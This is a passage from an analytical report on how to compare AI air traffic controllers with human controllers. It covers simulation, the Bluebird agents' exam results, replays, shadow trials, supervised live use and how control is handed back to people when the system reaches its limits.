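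Encounter frequencies are harder to estimate for an AI controller than for ACAS X. Collision avoidance systems respond to encounters that mostly arise from other people's decisions, so engineers can estimate how often they occur from radar records. A controller's decisions affect the encounters it will have to handle later. If an AI system tends to resolve conflicts by slowing aircraft down, it may produce many overtaking situations that hardly ever occur under human control. Testers would first have to let the system control whole nights of ordinary traffic, record which encounters arise, and use those frequencies instead of the ones recorded under human controllers.

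### Proving that some errors cannot happen

In formal verification, engineers describe the software and the aircraft as a mathematical model and prove that a certain error is impossible in every situation the model allows, rather than testing a sample of situations. A large learned model may be too complicated for this. Engineers could instead verify a small conventional program that checks each clearance before it goes out and blocks any that would put two aircraft at the same height within 5 miles of each other.

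The proof assumes that the model matches reality. It doesn't cover a pilot who obeys a clearance meant for another flight, or an aircraft whose altimeter is wrong, unless the engineers included those possibilities in the model. It also covers only the property they chose to prove. A program that blocked every clearance would never send a dangerous one, but it would also do nothing to separate two aircraft already on a collision course. The engineers would also need to prove that the system acts in time, which is harder because it depends on the pilots and the available airspace.

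Proxies, weighted simulation and proofs can all reduce the hours required, but their assumptions limit how strong the conclusion can be. Suppose a safety argument gives an accident rate of one in a billion flight hours, and the regulator is 99.9% sure its assumptions are right. If they are wrong, the rate might be one in 100,000. That 0.1% chance adds 0.001 × 0.00001 = 10⁻⁸ to the expected rate, which is ten times the calculated figure and about two-thirds of the 2001 target. Further simulations won't help at that point. The regulator needs a separate check on the assumptions, ideally with a simulator built from other data by another team.

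### Shared faults and software updates

The rule of three assumes that every flight hour is an independent test. This is often untrue when one AI system runs 20 sectors, because the same weather or data fault can affect all of them at once. In a year, the 20 sectors provide 7,300 sector-nights but only 365 different nights. If the system has a fault that appears in every sector when a rare kind of weather covers the region, a year without trouble shows only, at 95% confidence, that such nights make up less than about 0.8% of the total. There could still be three a year, each with up to 20 sectors in difficulty. Adding another 20 sectors in the same region would double the flight hours but would not lower this bound.

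An average accident rate is the same whether 20 losses happen on 20 different nights or in the same hour, so the pass mark should include a separate limit on failures that affect several sectors at once. Testing over several years and in different regions gives better evidence about shared faults than testing in many sectors at once.

Updates also limit the evidence, because flight hours collected with one version are evidence about the next only to the extent that the two behave alike. If the developer changes the model every six months, one night sector gives each version just 7,300 flight hours. Even with no losses of separation in that time, the record shows only that the version loses separation less than about once in 2,400 flight hours. Collecting 300,000 flight hours within six months would take 41 such sectors.

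EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ATS* (2019) calls for documented software assurance processes whenever a provider introduces or modifies software. These processes can show that the developer made and tested a change carefully, but they do not replace the flight hours of evidence lost because of the change. Engineers can often trace which functions a change to conventional software affects, but retraining a learned model may alter its behaviour in situations the developer never meant to touch, so flight hours logged before retraining are weaker evidence.

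A developer can rerun the full set of simulations overnight after an update, which no provider can do with its human controllers. The regulator should withhold part of the set from developers and replace that part regularly, or developers will gradually tune their systems to the test. EASA also expects providers to decide in advance what they will monitor to show that a safety case remains valid, including whether its assumptions still hold and critical proxies still match predictions.

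Each update also has to meet the original pass mark. If a regulator requires only that each new version be no more than 10% worse than the one before, five updates could raise the loss rate by 61% without any of them failing. Holding every version to the human standard from the first trial prevents this, provided the regulator keeps the recordings and scoring rules needed to repeat the comparison years later.

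## Running the comparison in exams, replays and shadow trials

As tests become more realistic, testers have less control over the situations the AI system faces. In a simulator exam, instructors invent the flights, while a replay uses flights from old radar recordings. A shadow trial uses live radar data, but only human controllers instruct the aircraft. Pilots follow the AI system's instructions only in supervised live use, while a controller watches. An instructor can fit several conflicts into a half-hour exam, but a quiet night sector may go for hours without a difficult one.

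Most of the published evidence comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. According to the University of Exeter, the partners hoped when they announced the £13.75 million project that live trials would end with an AI system running part of the airspace for the first time. NATS's *Project Bluebird* describes agents that would help controllers and potentially advise them. But Keane and colleagues place the agents between levels 2 and 3 of EASA's scale, because they choose and carry out clearances themselves, with some scope for a human to override them. So far the agents have done this only in the project's digital twin of the London centre's airspace and in artificial training sectors.

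### From a trainee course to a machine exam

The exam for Bluebird's agents, Machine Basic Training, comes from the five-month Area Basic course at the NATS training college. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes a course in which trainees study law, weather, aircraft performance and radio procedure in the classroom and control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises, where someone playing the pilots answers them by voice. The exercises take place in Medway, a fictional sector designed to present the usual problems of en-route control. Instructors grade six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. Human factors includes a trainee's attitude and resilience after a mistake.

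British law sets out what trainee controllers must learn. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator, adds detail, and an internal NATS document links the objectives to lessons and tests. NATS tests 39 of these objectives in practical exercises and others, such as knowledge of aviation law, in written and oral exams. In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the researchers adapted the practical part to test software. Developers can run their agents on the practice exercises as often as they like, but the three 30-minute exam exercises stay hidden. Instructors and a certified assessor then grade the agents as they would trainees.

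The workshops produced a more detailed list of 64 behaviours, mostly from an International Civil Aviation Organization manual. The machine exam covers 39 of them fully (the same number as the original objectives, although the lists differ), 3 in part and 22 not at all. Nine of the 22 concern communication. The agents send typed clearances through a software interface, so they don't have to speak clearly or notice when a pilot reads back the wrong height. They can also instruct several aircraft at the same moment, while a radio frequency carries one voice at a time. If a clearance and its readback take ten seconds, 100 clearances take up almost 17 minutes of a trainee's half hour, time that an agent doesn't need.

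Much of the coordination is missing too. The twin fixes the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so an agent has to deliver aircraft as agreed but doesn't negotiate by voice with those sectors' controllers. The twin also updates the flight strips, which trainees fill in by hand. Human factors are out of scope. The exam covers wind only in part, because testers can switch it off for an agent that cannot allow for it. The paper does not report whether either agent needed this, which is unfortunate because ensuring separation means allowing for wind.

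Leaving these tasks out is reasonable for a research project studying separation decisions, but it means an agent can be rated satisfactory in at most four of the six competencies. Even a full pass would therefore establish less than a trainee's pass does, and the missing tasks would need separate tests before any system controlled a real sector.

### Hawk and Falcon

Two agents have taken the exam. One of them, Hawk, follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts, studying training materials and discussing practice runs with instructors. It works through a decision tree, first applying rules for keeping aircraft apart, then rules for shortening routes and getting aircraft to their cruising heights sooner. In one exercise, two aircraft had to swap heights, and Hawk turned both so that they were far enough apart sideways to pass through each other's level.

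Falcon searches for the most efficient set of paths that is safe and gets every aircraft in the sector to its agreed exit. It represents each path as a series of points, each with a height, and adjusts the points with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variations and builds on the better ones.

Both agents received the same information and could issue the same clearances. Neither is a large learned model, so their results are weak evidence about the errors such a model would make. Developers can find and rewrite a rule that fails in Hawk, but correcting a fault in a neural network is much harder.

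### What the assessors decided

Both agents sat the exam in January 2025. Hawk's developers revised it and it sat again in August, but Falcon did not.

| Agent and exam date | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
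| Hawk, August 2025 | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory |

The written comments are more useful than the grades. In January, three aircraft under Hawk's control failed to reach their exit levels, one by enough to involve two other sectors. The developers made Hawk give more priority to exit levels, and in August every aircraft reached its level. After an assessor found Hawk's plans too short-term, they also changed it to detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. Falcon did well on coordination from the start because its developers had made the agreed exit a fixed requirement of the optimisation. But its solutions looked less like the techniques instructors teach, and it got lower marks than Hawk for controlling in the individual runs.

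On safety, the assessor wrote that Falcon had "no losses of separation in any of the exercises" but that there were "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". That comment must date from January, when Falcon took its only exam. For Hawk, the assessor similarly wrote that separation "was maintained throughout", but noted one unsafe clearance and "six examples of failures to ensure separation" in 90 minutes. Hawk apparently made the clearance safe only afterwards, by giving headings. The paper does not date this comment, and Hawk failed safety in both rounds. If the comment is from August, the faults survived the revision, but if it is from January, nobody has published what went wrong in the retest.

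In their account of the digital twin, Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk's August result as close to a passing grade and write that current agents are already nearing the performance of human controllers in routine scenarios. This is too generous. Hawk got three satisfactory grades out of four, but a candidate needs all four to pass, and the grade it missed matters most for a licence to control traffic. The paper on the exam is more careful and calls safety the most important area for development.

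Hawk's improvement may also be partly specific to the test. The August exam seems to have used the same three exercises as the January one. The developers could not see the exercises, but they had rewritten Hawk's rules in response to the assessors' comments on how it handled them. A trainee who resits an exam after detailed feedback has the same advantage. An agent seeking a permit should face new exercises each time, because each round of feedback lets developers tune it further to the old ones.

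The published results come from nine runs in total, or four and a half hours of simulated traffic. An agent could easily have been lucky or unlucky in just three exercises. The agents were also judged only by the standard for trainees, and they were prototypes that their developers expected to change.

### Were the instructors and the simulator reliable?

An exam graded by people is reliable only to the extent that the graders agree. The instructors' rank correlation of 0.59, mentioned earlier, comes from an experiment with 19 half-hour runs, each scored by at least seven instructors. The researchers converted recorded trainee runs so that the twin could display them, then mixed them with recordings of the agents. Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement on the ranking to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.64. Both figures were far lower when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

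This experiment nearly compared AI agents directly with people, since the same instructors scored both on the same display. However, the paper reports only how well the instructors agreed, not whether the trainees or the agents did better. The comparison would have been small, but no better one is public. NATS could now run a larger one fairly easily, because it already used a platform based on the twin's technology to assess human applicants in autumn 2025 (NATS, 2026).

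The exercises also have to be as difficult in the twin as in the college simulator. Their designers place the aircraft by hand to create particular conflicts, and if an aircraft climbs a little faster in the twin, the conflict might never occur. The researchers therefore took the clearances that trainees had issued at the college, repeated them in the twin at the same times, and compared the resulting flight paths.

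| Exam exercise | Trainee runs compared | Aircraft within the error limits | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

The error limits, which instructors suggested, were 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet, half the horizontal and vertical separation minimums. These limits are loose, since two aircraft each 2.5 miles out of place toward the other can turn a gap of 5 miles into none. The researchers checked by hand every aircraft outside the limits and found no conflict that had appeared or disappeared as a result. The average errors are much smaller and are good enough for an exam in which an instructor judges technique, but they would matter more in an automatic count of losses of separation. If two aircraft should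 pass 5.2 miles apart and the twin places each a quarter of a mile too close to the other, it records a gap of 4.7 miles and a loss of separation that the college simulator would not.

These figures compare one simulator with another. They show that the agents took roughly the same exam as the trainees, but they don't measure how either simulator differs from real flight.

### An agent that had to think faster

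*Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview from the service providers' trade body CANSO, gives another reason for one agent's failure. Richard Cannon, who leads Bluebird's research at NATS, said the exam ran in real time with an instructor watching, so the team had to limit how far ahead the agent could plan. The agent then responded quickly but sometimes struggled with long-term planning and teamwork, and it failed. Cannon concluded that processing power was the problem and that the agent's method was sound.

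Cannon did not name the agent, and the description doesn't quite fit either Falcon or Hawk. Of the two, only Falcon plans whole paths and needs a lot of computing, but it was satisfactory in coordination. Hawk failed coordination and retook the exam later in the year, as Cannon had said the agent would, but its developers changed its rules as well as its speed.

Cannon may be right about the method, but a regulator could not give the agent credit for it, any more than it could credit a controller who needed twice the available time to find the right answer. The test has to cover the complete system, on the hardware that will run it and at the speed of real traffic. A later version with more processing power and a longer planning horizon might do better, but it would be a different system and would have to be tested again.

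The agent's speed also limits how much evidence a simulator can produce. Pepper and colleagues report that the twin can run a single sector about 50 times faster than real time. At that rate, simulating the 1,825 hours that the night sector is open each year would take a day and a half. But the agent would also have to make decisions 50 times faster, which it couldn't do if it can barely keep up with an exam in real time. Its developers would then need to run many copies in parallel.

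### What controllers noticed

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers watch the agents Hawk and Falcon control a simulated sector and explain aloud what they thought of them. The display marked which other aircraft each agent treated as relevant to the one it was handling and, for Falcon, showed the planned path. The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling.

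In one case Hawk identified a risk that a faster aircraft would catch up with a slower one. The controllers objected that the difference was 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". Whether 12 knots matters depends on how far apart the aircraft are. At that speed difference the gap closes by 0.2 miles a minute, so two aircraft 10 miles apart would take 25 minutes to reach the 5-mile minimum and would probably have left the sector by then. From 6 miles apart they would take only five minutes. In another case Hawk kept an aircraft on a heading long after a competent controller would have let it resume its own route, and nobody watching could work out why.

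Procter and colleagues also mention that Hawk does not plan beyond its next clearance. Yet in August 2025 the assessor had graded its planning as satisfactory, noting that it positioned aircraft early to allow later climbs and descents. Good rules can produce behaviour that looks planned. An instructor who sees a trainee position an aircraft early can reasonably assume that the trainee has a plan and will apply the same thinking to a new problem, but that assumption would be wrong for Hawk. A grade based on behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of how software will cope with unfamiliar traffic than of how a person will.

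The controllers found Hawk easier to follow than Falcon, whose display showed plans for every aircraft at once. They also lost trust in an agent when they saw it repeat a mistake. The preliminary study reports no scores, and nobody controlled the same traffic for comparison, so it can help explain why controllers dislike an agent's decisions but cannot show that their own would have been safer.

### Agents without an exam result

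By January 2026 the Bluebird team had built five mature agents, but only Hawk and Falcon had taken the exam. One of the others uses reinforcement learning and combines its small adjustments into single instructions, the method described in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026). No published comparison tests this agent against controllers or trainees. Kent and colleagues note that developers often have to simplify the environment before reinforcement learning agents learn anything useful, so a high training score may be a poor guide to performance in a realistic sector.

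Mallard, the agent that simulates its plans before acting, has had only walkthroughs with controllers and tests in simple scenarios. It is designed for airspace with fixed GPS-guided lanes, where aircraft in the left and right lanes of a route stay 7 miles apart. If human controllers were tested without these lanes, part of any advantage Mallard showed would come from the lanes. The team also intends to test Mallard in the same digital twin that Mallard uses for planning, so a fair comparison would need a different simulator.

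### Replaying recorded traffic

Recorded traffic includes events that the instructors who wrote the Medway exercises may not have thought of, such as late arrivals, odd routes and aircraft that climbed unusually slowly. Testers can choose the rare hours they need from years of archives and give the same hour to ten controllers and ten versions of an agent.

Bluebird has run at least one such trial. Journalists Karp and Iannotta report in the magazine *Aerospace America* that an agent controlled historical traffic in the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while human controllers handled the layer above. The controllers then commented on the agent's performance. The Turing Institute called the results promising, but Karp and Iannotta give no figures. Controllers also told the developers where the twin was unrealistic, for instance when an aircraft arrived from the wrong place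 or a sector had the wrong shape. Because the agent and the controllers worked in different layers, the trial tested how they worked side by side and did not compare them on the same traffic.

A replay departs from the recording once the agent does something different from the controller who was on duty. In the twin, each aircraft follows its recorded path until it enters the test sector, and is then simulated until it leaves the airspace. Aircraft still on recorded paths can't react to the simulated ones. Suppose the real controller sent a flight out of the sector at 35,000 feet and the agent sends it out at 33,000. In the next sector it may fly straight at a recorded aircraft whose controller had no reason to move it. Testers then have to decide whether the agent or the replay caused the conflict. The best way to avoid this problem is to have people working in the neighbouring sectors,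 as in the London trial.

In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) tested language models with a different kind of replay. They transcribed the radio exchanges from a light aircraft's sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay, gave nine models the pilot's 36 transmissions one at a time, and compared the models' replies with those of the real controllers. Five sets of instructions, other variations and three repetitions brought the total to 540 conversations.

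The models sounded like controllers but often gave the wrong instruction. Another language model, acting as judge, gave them an average of about 4.1 out of 5 for handling call signs and 2.1 for operational correctness. GPT-5.4, the best of the nine overall, got 4.24 and 2.86. A human expert scored 180 of the same replies and was more lenient, giving an average of 3.79 for correctness where the judge gave 2.89. The expert also ranked correctness lowest, but could see the judge's scores while scoring, which probably made the two sets of scores more similar.

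As a comparison with human controllers, this test was unfair to the models. They had no radar picture, live weather or information about other traffic, and a person with only the transcript could not have done the job either. The test also counted the real controller's reply as the right one, although several may have been acceptable. In other respects it was too lenient, because the judge saw only the replies in each condition that most resembled the real ones. The test covered a single flight, the pilot's words stayed the same whatever the model had just said, and newer models have appeared since. The results concern radio conversation and do not show how well any model keeps aircraft apart. Some projects do train language models for that task. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026), which describes one such project for small drones, notes that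 most earlier work used language models for support or as an interface, and that only some studies let them issue commands in simulation.

In half of the experiment's conversations, each model saw its own earlier replies as the history of the flight. In the other half, it saw what the real controllers had said. This made almost no difference when the instructions were light. When models had the most elaborate instructions and a sample transcript to learn from, the similarity of their replies to the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.159 with their own history and 0.224 with the true one. In one conversation, a model working from its own history answered "Roger" three times in a row and failed to pass the aircraft on to the next airport. Given the true history, it issued the correct instruction. Any replay that keeps putting the human's decisions back into the record can therefore hide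 errors that would build up if the system were on its own.

### Why a shadow trial still depends on a simulator

A shadow trial uses live traffic, which removes the suspicion that testers chose convenient cases. The system has to keep pace with the real feed, including its gaps and delays. Testers can see whether it detects that a radar source has failed or that traffic is about to exceed the system's operating domain. Because nobody acts on its instructions, the provider can run it in twenty sectors at once without first getting permission to use it in any of them.

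The drawback is that the real aircraft obey the human controller. Suppose that, in the crossing described at the beginning, the controller descends the northbound flight, while the AI system would have turned the airliner. The radar will show the northbound flight descending and the airliner flying straight on, so it can't show whether the turn would have worked.

Testers can handle this in two ways. They can keep feeding the system the real positions, so that after each decision it sees the result of the controller's choice instead of its own. This tests single decisions on real traffic, but errors that build up stay hidden, as they did in the radio test, because the controller's choices keep correcting the situation. Or testers can let the simulated aircraft obey the system in a digital twin. The system then has to deal with the results of its own decisions, but from that moment its traffic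 is simulated.

The simulated part can quickly drift from reality. A 10-knot speed error becomes a position error of 2.5 miles in 15 minutes, which is half the separation minimum, and the twin's predicted descent rates can be wrong by hundreds of feet per minute. Such errors can make the simulation show losses of separation that would not have happened, or miss ones that would have. A twin in which pilots always respond promptly would also make any system look safer than it is.

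Coordination with neighbouring sectors adds a subtler error. If the real controller phones the next sector and asks for an aircraft to arrive lower, the AI system receives it at that convenient height without having asked. At other times the system would make a request of its own, but no one would receive it because data flows only one way.

Comparing the system's record in the twin with the controllers' record in reality would be a mistake. Suppose that over a month the real controllers have no losses of separation and the AI system has four in the twin. Testers could replay the controllers' clearances in the twin and find three losses there too. Most of the apparent difference would then come from the twin. But this replay is unfair to the controllers because it repeats their recorded clearances even where a controller who saw the simulated aircraft climbing too slowly would have issued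 a different one.

A better design would give a second group of controllers the same live traffic in their own copy of the twin, without showing them what their colleagues did with the real aircraft. The system and the second group would face the same simulated winds and pilots. One hundred nights of five hours would take 500 hours of controllers' time, which a provider seriously considering automation could spare. The results from the controllers handling the real aircraft would still be useful, because the difference between their results and the second group's would indicate how much the twin, and the knowledge that no real aircraft is at stake, distort the result.

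The digital twin also needs to be assured. Pepper and colleagues note that no detailed published standards exist for digital twins in air traffic management, and that it is unclear whether a twin and the agents in it should be assured separately or together. For a shadow trial, it seems right to assure them at least partly together, because a twin may be accurate enough for the clearances that controllers usually give but inaccurate for an unusual manoeuvre that an agent chooses.

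### The trial planned for 2026

Bluebird's partners planned to run a shadow trial in 2026, using a design that Karp and Iannotta described before Easter 2025. An agent would receive live aircraft positions and the other information that controllers have, and would instruct digital aircraft in the twin. The researchers would then compare its performance with that of the controllers at the London centre in Swanwick. Data would leave the operations building over a one-way link protected by firewalls, so that nothing could reach the real control system. The team had not yet chosen the agent. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* also lists the trials as an aim of the project, which was due to end in 2026.

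No result seems to have been published by early December 2026, and no source confirms that the trial took place. In January, Keane and colleagues wrote that the project was still "aiming to perform" what they called the world's first live shadow trial of a sector. They stated that they were not yet claiming the twin had been assured for its intended use, and that its ability to handle one-way live data was in development. However, a paper by Pepper and colleagues from the same month describes a live feed that already lets the twin copy current traffic. NATS's March update, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), reports two engineering prizes but does not mention the trial, and neither does the November paper by Procter and colleagues.

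The lack of published results doesn't prove that the trial failed or never happened. The results of the January 2025 exam took about a year to appear in a full paper, so results from a trial in the summer of 2026 might not be public until 2027. But for now, nobody can cite a shadow trial as evidence that an AI system controls live traffic as well as people do.

To judge a report of the trial, if one appears, readers will need to know how many hours the trial ran and in what traffic, whether the researchers chose the agent and the measures beforehand, and whether the simulated aircraft followed the agent's instructions or the twin kept resetting them to the real aircraft's positions. They will also need results for human controllers working in the same twin. Without those, the comparison could not separate the agent's skill from the simulator's errors.

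### Supervised live use

Only live use can show how real pilots respond to a system's clearances, and it can begin with the system advising a controller. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, an example case on an online platform for safety arguments, describes a hypothetical trial in one sector of the London centre. A reinforcement-learning agent would recommend clearances, and a controller could accept, change or override each one while CAA staff observed. The agent would first have to take Machine Basic Training, and the twin would keep running alongside the trial as a further check. On current evidence, the training requirement would be a serious obstacle, because no Bluebird agent is known to have been satisfactory on safety.

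In a live trial, the result depends on both the system and the controller supervising it. Suppose the system recommends 10,000 clearances, the controller changes 100 of them, and no aircraft lose separation. Testers can't tell from this whether the system would have been safe alone. They can simulate the 100 clearances as the system first recommended them, and might find that four would have led to a loss of separation. Four is probably an undercount, because the controller may have accepted other poor clearances and corrected them later with another instruction. Testers need to record these later corrections as well as the initial changes.

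To measure what the system adds, the provider could randomly choose which nights the controller gets its advice. This would prevent the provider from switching the system on only when the weather is good. At 40 flight hours a night, 50 nights with the advice and 50 without would give 2,000 flight hours of each. That is far too few to compare losses of separation, but enough to compare how often clearances ensure separation, how many instructions pilots receive and how far aircraft fly.

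A good result from a system that only advises controllers would not carry over to one that issues its own clearances, because a controller who no longer has to approve each clearance may not check them all. The provider would have to repeat the trial at EASA's level 2B, with the system issuing clearances to real aircraft and a supervisor ready to step in. A regulator would have to grant the system limited legal autonomy for that trial, based only on exams, replays and shadow trials.

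## Returning control to people when the AI reaches its limits

A supervisor can step in only if someone or something notices the problem while there is still time to understand the traffic and reach the pilots. In a handback, the AI system returns control of one aircraft or a whole sector to a human controller. Difficult traffic often pushes the system out of its operating domain, so the controller tends to take over when the traffic is hardest to manage.

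### From detection to acceptance

The system first has to detect that it is leaving its domain. A storm moving at 30 knots takes an hour to get from 60 miles away to 30, so in the night sector a controller could follow the traffic for most of that hour before taking over, but a data link can fail without warning. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing a digital controller for upper airspace, and a student thesis, Diedrich's *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung* (2026), compares ways for it to return aircraft to people. Diedrich proposes that it hand over an aircraft at the latest when TCAS orders a climb or descent, the ground system raises a short-term conflict alert, or the pilot sets an emergency transponder code. These are last resorts, because a short-term alert leaves a couple of minutes at most.

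The alert has to show the controller which aircraft are being handed back, why, and how much time is left. Users of an early DLR prototype said that a handback should never come without a reason, and that even two mouse clicks were too many. Experts at Diedrich's own workshop favoured a countdown and concluded that both aircraft in a conflict should be handed back together. They saw no advantage in having the controller and the software share control of an aircraft. Dividing the pair between them could be dangerous, because if the controller climbed one aircraft while the software climbed the other, the two would meet again at a higher level.

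Traffic also has to stay safe until the controller is ready to take over. If the system still works, it can keep issuing clearances. Otherwise, only the clearances that pilots already have can keep the aircraft apart. Eurocontrol's ARGOS relies on this idea in its most automated mode, which Diedrich describes as running without a controller's oversight. If an aircraft loses its data link or has not carried out a clearance within two minutes, the traffic is supposed to stay safe "for a certain period" while the controller gets involved again. The length of that period is critical because two aircraft flying head-on at 480 knots each get 32 nautical miles closer during the two-minute wait alone.

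Next, the controller needs the traffic picture. Radar shows where the aircraft are, but the system must also pass on the height each aircraft is cleared to, any messages pilots have not answered, any agreements with neighbouring sectors and whatever it was about to do. Finally, the controller confirms acceptance and the software stops sending clearances. Without that confirmation, the software might stop while the controller still assumes it is working. If nobody confirms within, say, 15 seconds, the alarm should go to a supervisor and the neighbouring sectors.

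### What to do with the traffic meanwhile

A provider can prepare several fallbacks to reduce the work that lands on the controller.

| Fallback | What it achieves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze levels: aircraft level off at the next safe height and stay there | Removes conflicts caused by climbs and descents | Does nothing for two aircraft already converging at the same height |
| Stop new entries | Stops the workload from growing; the sector empties as flights leave | Leaves existing conflicts unsolved and gives the neighbours more work |
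| Transfer aircraft to neighbouring sectors | Brings in controllers who are already alert | Needs spare capacity, working radios and neighbours that do not have the same fault |

When levels are frozen, an aircraft halfway through a climb can't stop just anywhere, because another may be cruising 300 feet above. Before each climb, the system would have to work out a safe stopping height and include it in the original clearance, since a new one can't be sent over a broken data link.

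Stopping new aircraft from entering the sector empties it slowly. The night sector gets a new flight about every two minutes, and each takes 15 minutes to cross. An aircraft five minutes from the boundary is only 40 miles away, so a neighbouring controller has to turn it or put it in a holding pattern almost at once. The sector should be nearly empty after 15 minutes, so this is a good fallback for a slow failure but a poor one for an urgent conflict.

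Controllers already have a procedure for transfers. Diedrich summarises the international rules for a complete failure of the ground radios: the controller informs the neighbouring sectors at once, asks them to help separate the aircraft and guide them out, and has them hold or reroute other traffic. This works if the neighbours are unaffected. If one AI system runs 20 sectors of 8 aircraft each and fails in all of them, 160 aircraft need controllers at the same time. With one controller on duty per sector, each gets 8 aircraft. Automation is attractive because it saves on staffing, but if the provider has given each controller four sectors, each gets 32 aircraft, far more than one person can normally handle.

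The three fallbacks work best together. Stopping new aircraft from entering the sector should come first because it rarely does harm. A controller should then deal with urgent conflicts directly while neighbouring sectors take the easy flights.

### The time budget

Suppose two aircraft approach each other head-on at 35,000 feet, each at 480 knots. One should have climbed to 36,000 feet but has not, and the data link has just failed, so the system calls a controller. The aircraft are 45 nautical miles apart and close at 16 miles a minute. They lose the 5-mile separation after

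(45 − 5) / 16 = 2.5 minutes, or 150 seconds.

In 2015, NASA came close to measuring how long a controller needs to regain a picture of the traffic. *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, describes a simulation in which eight retired controllers sat in front of a radar display that stayed blank until the software predicted a conflict. All the traffic then appeared, with the two conflicting aircraft highlighted. The sector held up to 18 or 22 aircraft, depending on the run. *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, by Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, reports that the controllers took an average of 43 to 48 seconds from the appearance of the traffic to the clearance, which includes both regaining the picture and deciding what to do.

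The table uses 48 seconds and assumes 5 seconds for detection and the alert. As in the earlier crossing example, a pilot starts the manoeuvre 25 seconds after the controller begins to speak, and climbing 1,000 feet takes a minute. A turn has to start well before the 150 seconds are up because the aircraft takes time to move sideways. Each turn is 30 degrees, with the aircraft banked at 25 degrees.

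| Seconds | One aircraft climbs | One aircraft turns | Both aircraft turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Detection and alert | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Regaining the picture and deciding | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Speaking, readback and pilot's reaction | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| Time the manoeuvre needs | 60 | 68 | 33 |
| Left over | 12 | 4 | 29 |

The average controller, who only just succeeds, is the wrong basis for a safety margin. Mercer and colleagues report that the controllers in the blank-screen test issued 49% of their clearances within 30 seconds. Since the average was about 47 seconds, the slower half must have averaged more than a minute. A controller who takes 65 seconds is 5 seconds late with the climb and 13 seconds late with the single turn. Pilots' reaction times also vary. The French controllers whom Degaugue and colleagues tested seemed to allow at least 47 seconds for a pilot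 to react. If a pilot takes that long, even the average controller would be 10 seconds late with the climb.

The real deadline is earlier still because TCAS would issue its own orders about 134 seconds in, with the aircraft still 9 miles apart, and the controller would then have to stop steering them. Those orders would probably prevent a collision, but the handback would have failed, because its purpose is to solve the problem before the last safety system has to act.

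The NASA figures may be optimistic for other reasons. The participants were sitting at the display and knew that a conflict would appear. They issued very few clearances with less than 200 seconds left before the predicted loss of separation, so they were seldom under as much pressure as in this example. However, some of them had to untangle overlapping labels first, which better software could prevent. The much shorter times from studies of drivers taking over from automated cars, 3 to 20 seconds according to the UK Government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, would be misleading in a sector because a driver can brake at once, whereas a controller has to act through a pilot.

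The best remedy is for the system to request help earlier. If every clearance kept aircraft apart for 15 minutes without further instructions, a controller would have time to take over even after a total failure. An airliner covers 120 miles in 15 minutes, so two flying head-on and due to lose separation in that time are now 245 miles apart, and the system would need to know what neighbouring sectors were planning. For conflicts that appear later, a separate program could send an emergency turn without waiting for anyone. NASA tested this in an earlier simulation, in which software sent avoiding turns once two minutes or less remained. Such a program needs a working data link, so it would not have helped here.

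### Failures that trigger no alert

The time budget applies only if the system detects that it has a problem. Drogoul and Palanque (2024), in *Over the Loop, Inside the Loop or Outside the Loop?*, cite a 2023 study of software that looks for debris on runways. The software found 1,566 objects and missed 215, or 12% of those present. Newer software may well do better, but no program can request help with an object it has not detected. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) calls quiet failure the worst case in automated driving, since the driver may not realise they need to intervene.

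The first sign of a missed conflict in a sector might be the short-term alert. If it sounds two minutes before the loss of separation, the average controller in the blank-screen test would complete the climb 13 seconds late. Some warnings come even later. According to Scientific American, tower controllers saw warnings at least 20 seconds before the collision near Reagan National in January 2025 and tried to notify both aircraft, but could not prevent it. A provider would need either a second conflict detector, built separately from the AI system, that predicts conflicts much further ahead, or a supervisor who actually follows the traffic.

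### Can people supervise a system that rarely fails?

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers a conflict-detection aid in a simulator. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and their mental workload fell. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than they were without it. An aid can therefore help on average but leave people less likely to catch the cases it gets wrong. *Managing System Disturbances in ATM* (Shorrock and Straeter, 2004), a Eurocontrol report that draws on interviews with 30 air traffic staff, describes the same problem as a paradox in which people become less reliable monitors as the automation becomes more reliable.

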